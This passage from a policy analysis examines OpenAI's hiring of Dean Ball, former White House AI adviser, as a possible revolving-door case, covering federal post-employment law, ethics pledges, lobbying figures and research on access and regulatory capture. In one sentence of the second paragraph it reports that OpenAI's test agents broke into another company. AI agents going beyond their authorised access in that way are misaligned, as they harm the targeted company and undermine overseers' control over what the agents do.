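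OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll in November, two months after he left the Pentagon as Army secretary. He took a new role on the use of AI in national security (Carter, 2026, *OpenAI hires ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit*). OpenAI may have wanted to repair its relationship with the Pentagon, or may just have wanted more defence work. Driscoll had far better military connections than Ball.

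Washington became less friendly to AI companies in the autumn, for reasons that went well beyond Ball. Curi (2026) reported in October, in *Washington's message to AI execs*, that people close to the White House and Congress saw the industry's leaders in general as a growing political liability. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expected the companies to face a harsher Washington after the November elections. OpenAI had also let its test agents break into another company, which gave officials a much better reason to distrust it than anything Ball had posted. If its relations with Washington did cool, it would be hard to tell how much Ball contributed.

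Some of the harm to OpenAI would not be public, because agencies don't usually announce that they decided not to offer a company a contract, and officials who stop returning calls rarely explain why. Ball may also be less useful than OpenAI hoped if officials ignore good proposals because his name is on them. OpenAI could then need someone else to present his team's work.

The hire could also have increased a risk that has not yet led to any harm. Suppose officials' dislike of Ball doubled the chance of the government forcing one of OpenAI's models off the market in a given year, from 3% to 6%. That would be a serious problem for a company preparing to sell shares, but there would still be a 94% chance of no forced removal that year. Five quiet months are therefore weak evidence against an increase of this size, though they are better evidence that officials were not determined to punish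 OpenAI quickly.

### Predictions that Ball would leave

In August, Roetzer doubted that the arrangement would last. He expected the administration to keep up the pressure and thought Ball would quit if OpenAI asked him to tone down his writing. The administration badly wanted Ball gone, but so far he has stayed. OpenAI's website still gave his title as Head of Strategic Futures when it published his Harvard lecture on 18 November. Roetzer set no date, so he could still be right.

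Roetzer also suggested watching for a quieter newsletter from Ball or a softer tone towards the administration. There are some signs that his tone has softened. In "Clawed", Ball had called the country's leaders cartoonish and accused the Pentagon of acting maliciously. The Harvard Crimson's report on his October lecture quoted no attack on Trump or his officials. On OpenAI's blog, Ball still worries that a government could use AI to escape its citizens' control, but he treats this as a danger under any government.

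He may have softened because of the pressure, or because a lecture on the distant future was the wrong place to retaliate. His newsletter is better evidence of whether the pressure changed what he says than the blog or the lecture, because OpenAI does not edit it.

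## Is the hire a case of the revolving door?

The hire is a case of the revolving door in the ordinary sense, because Ball left a White House job on AI policy and within a year joined a company that the policy affects. But nothing on the public record suggests that he broke a rule, and federal law on former officials barely restricts a move like his. Research on the revolving door also suggests that his old contacts are a smaller concern than the fact that OpenAI now pays an influential writer on how to regulate AI labs.

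### What federal law forbids

The main law is section 207 of title 18 of the US Code, which GovInfo, the government's document service, publishes in full. It is a criminal law, but it does not stop former officials from taking any particular job. It limits whom they may try to influence on behalf of a new employer. For people leaving the executive branch, there are three main limits:

- **Lifetime bar:** Former officials may never contact the government for someone else about a specific matter, such as a contract or an investigation, if they worked on it personally and substantially. The matter must have involved particular people or companies at the time.
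- **Two-year bar:** The same limit applies for two years to specific matters that were pending under an official's responsibility during their last year, even if they did no work on them.
- **One-year bar:** Senior staff may not try to influence their former agency on any official matter for a year.

A former official can never lobby the government about a contract they negotiated with a software company, but they can lobby it about a national software strategy they wrote, because no particular company is a party to the strategy.

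The law also allows most behind-the-scenes advice. Former officials can tell their new colleagues whom to call and which arguments will work, with narrow exceptions such as trade negotiations. A former White House adviser can lobby Congress the day after leaving, because the limits on contact apply to executive agencies and the courts.

Ball's best-known work in government, the AI Action Plan and the two executive orders, falls outside the lifetime and two-year bars because it set general policy and had no particular company as a party. His other duties could have included matters that the bars cover. For example, he co-chaired the steering committee for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and AI tools, some of them donated by companies. If he worked on one company's agreement with that programme, he could never lobby the government about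 that agreement. Ball did not work on the Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic, which would also be covered.

It is unclear whether the one-year bar applied to Ball. For most civilian staff it depends on pay, and the threshold in 2025 was about $195,000. If the anonymous officials who called him a junior-to-mid-level analyst were right, he was probably exempt. If he counted as senior, the bar lasted until August 2026, about five weeks after he started at OpenAI. During those weeks it would have prohibited him from lobbying OSTP for the company, and probably anyone else in the Executive Office of the President. The only exchanges between Ball and officials that journalists reported from that period were quarrels on X.

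### Did an ethics pledge apply?

The hire is almost certainly not a case of the revolving door. Recent presidents have added to the law by making their appointees sign a pledge. President Biden's appointees promised not to lobby senior executive branch officials for the rest of his administration, according to a summary by the Department of the Interior. The Hill's *Trump axes Biden-era ethics order, lobbying restrictions* (2025) reports that Biden also lengthened the waiting period before some lobbying and imposed a one-year ban on "shadow lobbying", in which former officials advise lobbyists instead of making the calls themselves.

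Trump revoked Biden's ethics order on 20 January 2025, three months before Ball joined OSTP. The Washington Examiner's *Watchdog groups press Trump to reimpose ethics executive order* notes that he did not replace it. In his first term, Trump had imposed his own pledge, which barred appointees from lobbying their former agency for five years. PolitiFact describes it slightly too broadly, as a five-year ban on all lobbying.

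A pledge like Biden's would not have prevented the hire. Ball could still have written essays, drafted bills for Congress and advised OpenAI on its internal governance. It would mainly have kept him from lobbying Trump officials until at least January 2029, and many of them do not want to hear from him anyway.

### The Revolving Door Project's case

The Revolving Door Project mentions Ball's time in the White House alongside OpenAI's lobbying spending. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying about AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy. The group also lists $660,000 in payments to four outside firms: Miller Strategies, Akin Gump, DLA Piper and Mercury Public Affairs. Adding the two figures would probably count those payments twice, because companies normally include what they pay outside firms in their own totals.

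These are small sums for a company of OpenAI's size, but they leave out much of what OpenAI spends on influencing policy. Federal disclosure rules cover contact with officials and legislators and the work that supports it, so most of the cost of a team that writes papers and essays would not appear. The federal figures also exclude state lobbying. In 2024 OpenAI paid one firm, DeVeau Burr Group, $107,750 to lobby on AI bills that included California's SB 1047.

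The group also points out that Ball and OpenAI agree on important questions. Both opposed SB 1047, and both want federal law to preempt state AI laws. The group does not allege that Ball did OpenAI a favour while he was in government.

The Next Web (2026) raised a more general worry, that the hire made it harder to see the line between writing the rules and benefiting from them. This is fair, but OpenAI benefits from the plan much as its competitors do. Faster permits for data centres help Google and Anthropic too. The plan also encouraged open-weight models, which compete with the models OpenAI charges for.

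The ten months between Ball's leaving the White House and announcing the OpenAI job are only weak evidence against a revolving door. If OpenAI had wanted to reward him for something he did in office, or to use his contacts while they were recent, it would probably have hired him sooner. But his knowledge of how to draft federal policy will be useful for years, and he started at OpenAI slightly before the end of the one-year wait that the law imposes on senior staff.

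He spent those months writing and teaching, which gives OpenAI a reason to hire him that has little to do with his government job. Graves and Bodach welcomed the appointment and praised both his research at their think tank, FAI, and his work on the plan. But FAI has ties to the government. The Revolving Door Project notes that Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP, used to sit on FAI's board, and that several former FAI staff and fellows have joined the administration. One of them, Sophia Brown-Heidenreich, is a senior adviser at CAISI. Ball remains an FAI fellow, so he may still have friendly contacts in government.

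His quarrel with the administration is better evidence in his favour. It would be strange to hire someone for his influence over officials he was insulting in public. One former colleague, David Sacks, later accused him of confessing to a strategy of regulatory capture. But the quarrel is mostly with political appointees, who will eventually leave, and career staff may still take his calls.

### Access to officials

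The best-known evidence that lobbyists sell access comes from *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012), which examined how the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator changed when that senator left office. The senator's departure doesn't change what a lobbyist knows about tax law or Senate procedure, so if revenue falls at that moment, the likely reason is that clients had been paying for the connection.

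The lobbyists' revenue fell by 24% on average, or about $120,000 for a lobbyist who brought in $500,000 a year. The drop was immediate and long-lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been more senior. Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), a blog post on an earlier version of the paper, quotes the finding that the drop did not continue an existing trend and also appeared in a small group of cases where the senator left unexpectedly. This is evidence against the possibility that the lobbyists' business was already declining or that clients saw a retirement coming.

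Some of the remaining 76% of revenue probably came from the lobbyists' other contacts, but some must have come from skill and knowledge that they kept.

Ball had little access left to sell when OpenAI hired him, so the company was probably paying mainly for something else. The study is only loosely comparable to Ball's case, because it covers Senate staff who became lobbyists, while Ball came from the White House and OpenAI says he does research. But it suggests that access would be a much more plausible explanation if OpenAI began sending Ball to meetings with officials he knew from OSTP or FAI.

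### The hope of a later job

The revolving door can also affect officials before they leave office, because they may go easy on a company they hope to work for. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, cites 2018 research by Tabakovic and Wollmann that found this pattern at the US patent office, where examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them.

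Researchers can compare how a patent examiner treats different firms because each examiner makes hundreds of similar decisions. They can't do that for Ball, who worked on one plan. His views don't seem to have changed much when he entered government, which is the next best thing to check. He says the plan ended up close to notes he made in February 2025, two months before he joined. He had also opposed SB 1047 in 2024.

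It is harder to rule out that the general prospect of a job at an AI lab influenced Ball. He had talked with OpenAI's leaders over several years, and anyone who works on AI policy knows that the labs pay well. An official who hopes to work at a lab might be a little kinder to the whole industry without favouring any one company. Federal law restricts officials' work on matters affecting a company they are negotiating with for a job, but it can't do much about a general hope of working in the industry. There is no public evidence that Ball and OpenAI discussed a job while he was in government, and by his account the company had only recently approached him as of June 2026.

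### Expertise and influence over ideas

Expertise is the explanation that best fits Ball's hire. He knows how White House documents are written and cleared, and he had published detailed proposals for regulating AI labs. OpenAI could use both even if he never contacted a former colleague.

Hiring former officials can be good for the public, since a lab that understands government may propose laws that work better. But OSTP is a small office, and by Ball's own account few officials know the labs well. If people who learn to make AI policy in government then leave for the labs, officials will depend more on the companies for advice.

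Wei and colleagues looked at how this sort of dependence could lead to regulatory capture. In January and February 2024, they held 17 anonymous interviews with congressional staff, academics, think tank researchers and others. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They asked which policy outcomes would count as capture and how companies were trying to influence policy.

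Some experts did not think the revolving door was a major problem in AI yet, while others expected it to grow once governments passed AI rules. One predicted that whoever wrote the first rules would be "highly sought after", and that movement between government and AI companies could reach the scale seen in the defence industry. OpenAI's hiring of Ball, the main drafter of the AI Action Plan, fits this prediction, although the plan was not a binding regulation.

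The experts were more worried about subtler kinds of influence. They mentioned agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider, in 15 of the 17 interviews. They mentioned direct advocacy in 13 and industry's influence on academic research in 10. A former congressional staffer said that companies don't need to pay people to change their views, because they can support those who already agree with them.

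Ball fits that last description closely. He already agreed with OpenAI about preemption and SB 1047 when it hired him, and the job gave him a team, a blog and a better-known title. He also kept his place at FAI, and the Revolving Door Project still lists his posts at Heritage and Yale.

Suppose a congressional aide wants an independent opinion on how to audit AI labs. She reads Ball's 2025 paper, then an FAI essay that cites it, and recommends that auditors check each lab only against its own safety plan. Nobody from OpenAI has lobbied her, and she may not know where Ball now works. He wrote the paper before he took the job, so he was not writing for OpenAI, but the company still benefits from the reputation the paper gave him.

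Ball described something close to this in that paper, writing that regulated firms often shape rules in subtle ways that reflect their business interests, and that the process "need not be a corrupt one". He was arguing against a central AI regulator, but the point also applies to a respected writer on a lab's payroll.

This would not automatically be regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues use that term only when industry influence produces a policy that harms the public interest, and most of the people they interviewed did not think US AI policy had been captured. If Congress adopted one of Ball's ideas and the resulting law made AI safer, OpenAI would have influenced the law without capturing it. But the interviews took place nearly three years ago, before the Trump administration and the states adopted most of the policies at issue here.

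### Would stricter rules help?

A longer ban on lobbying would have made little difference to Ball, because it would not have covered research. To prevent hires like his, Congress would have to bar former advisers from working for AI companies at all, and that might discourage experts from entering government.

Research published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that revolving door laws involve a trade-off because they discourage some people from running for office. Using data from 1968 to 2022, it compared state legislators in states that had such laws with those in states that adopted them later or never did. The laws reduced the number of new candidates per district by about 13%, or 0.12 from an average of 0.91. Sitting legislators also became slightly more likely to run again, by 3.1 percentage points from a base of 78%.

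An adviser who spends four months at OSTP is in a very different position from an elected legislator, so the effect may not be the same size. But AI specialists can earn far more in industry than in government, and they might be even more reluctant to give up their next job. FAI, Yale and Heritage could instead disclose Ball's OpenAI job wherever they publish or advertise his work. That would deal with the congressional aide's problem without keeping anyone out of government.

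### Other former officials at AI companies

Dan Driscoll is a much clearer case of the revolving door than Ball. He stepped down as Army secretary in September, and OpenAI hired him two months later as senior counselor for national security modernisation. His main focus is helping US allies use AI responsibly, according to *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* (Constantin, 2026). As Army secretary, he oversaw nearly a million soldiers and more than 265,000 civilians. OpenAI does business with his former department, and agreed in February to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network.

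Driscoll also left after months of tension with his boss, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. But he went to law school with Vice President JD Vance, so he probably still has better access to the administration than Ball does.

The law also restricts Driscoll much more. An Army secretary counts as senior, so he cannot lobby the Defense Department for OpenAI until September 2027. The two-year bar is also broad in his case, because he was responsible for almost every Army contract pending in his last year. Advising allied governments is one of the more useful things he can do for OpenAI in the meantime, which may partly explain why the company gave him that focus.

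OpenAI's three new state policy staff are a weaker example of the revolving door. They have government or political experience, but OpenAI mostly recruited them from policy and security work at other companies. Jessica Schumer, for instance, had led Amazon's policy work in New York, Curi reported. Her family tie to the Senate's Democratic leader, which no post-employment law covers, may matter more than her job in the Obama administration.

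Other AI companies have made hires that look more like attempts to gain political access. Wei and colleagues describe how a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. They also mention Cédric O, a former senior French official who had criticised the technology industry. After co-founding the French AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. Ball has not done anything comparable in public.

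Democrats may be the largest group of former officials at AI companies. The Revolving Door Project has counted more than 100 former senior Biden officials who went to work in the AI industry, including at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. It found 22 of them at OpenAI, more than at any other AI firm in its tracker. Some may have had little choice about leaving government when Trump took office. Their connections are probably less useful while Republicans hold the White House, but if a Democrat wins in 2028, OpenAI will employ a good number of people who used to work with the new administration's officials.
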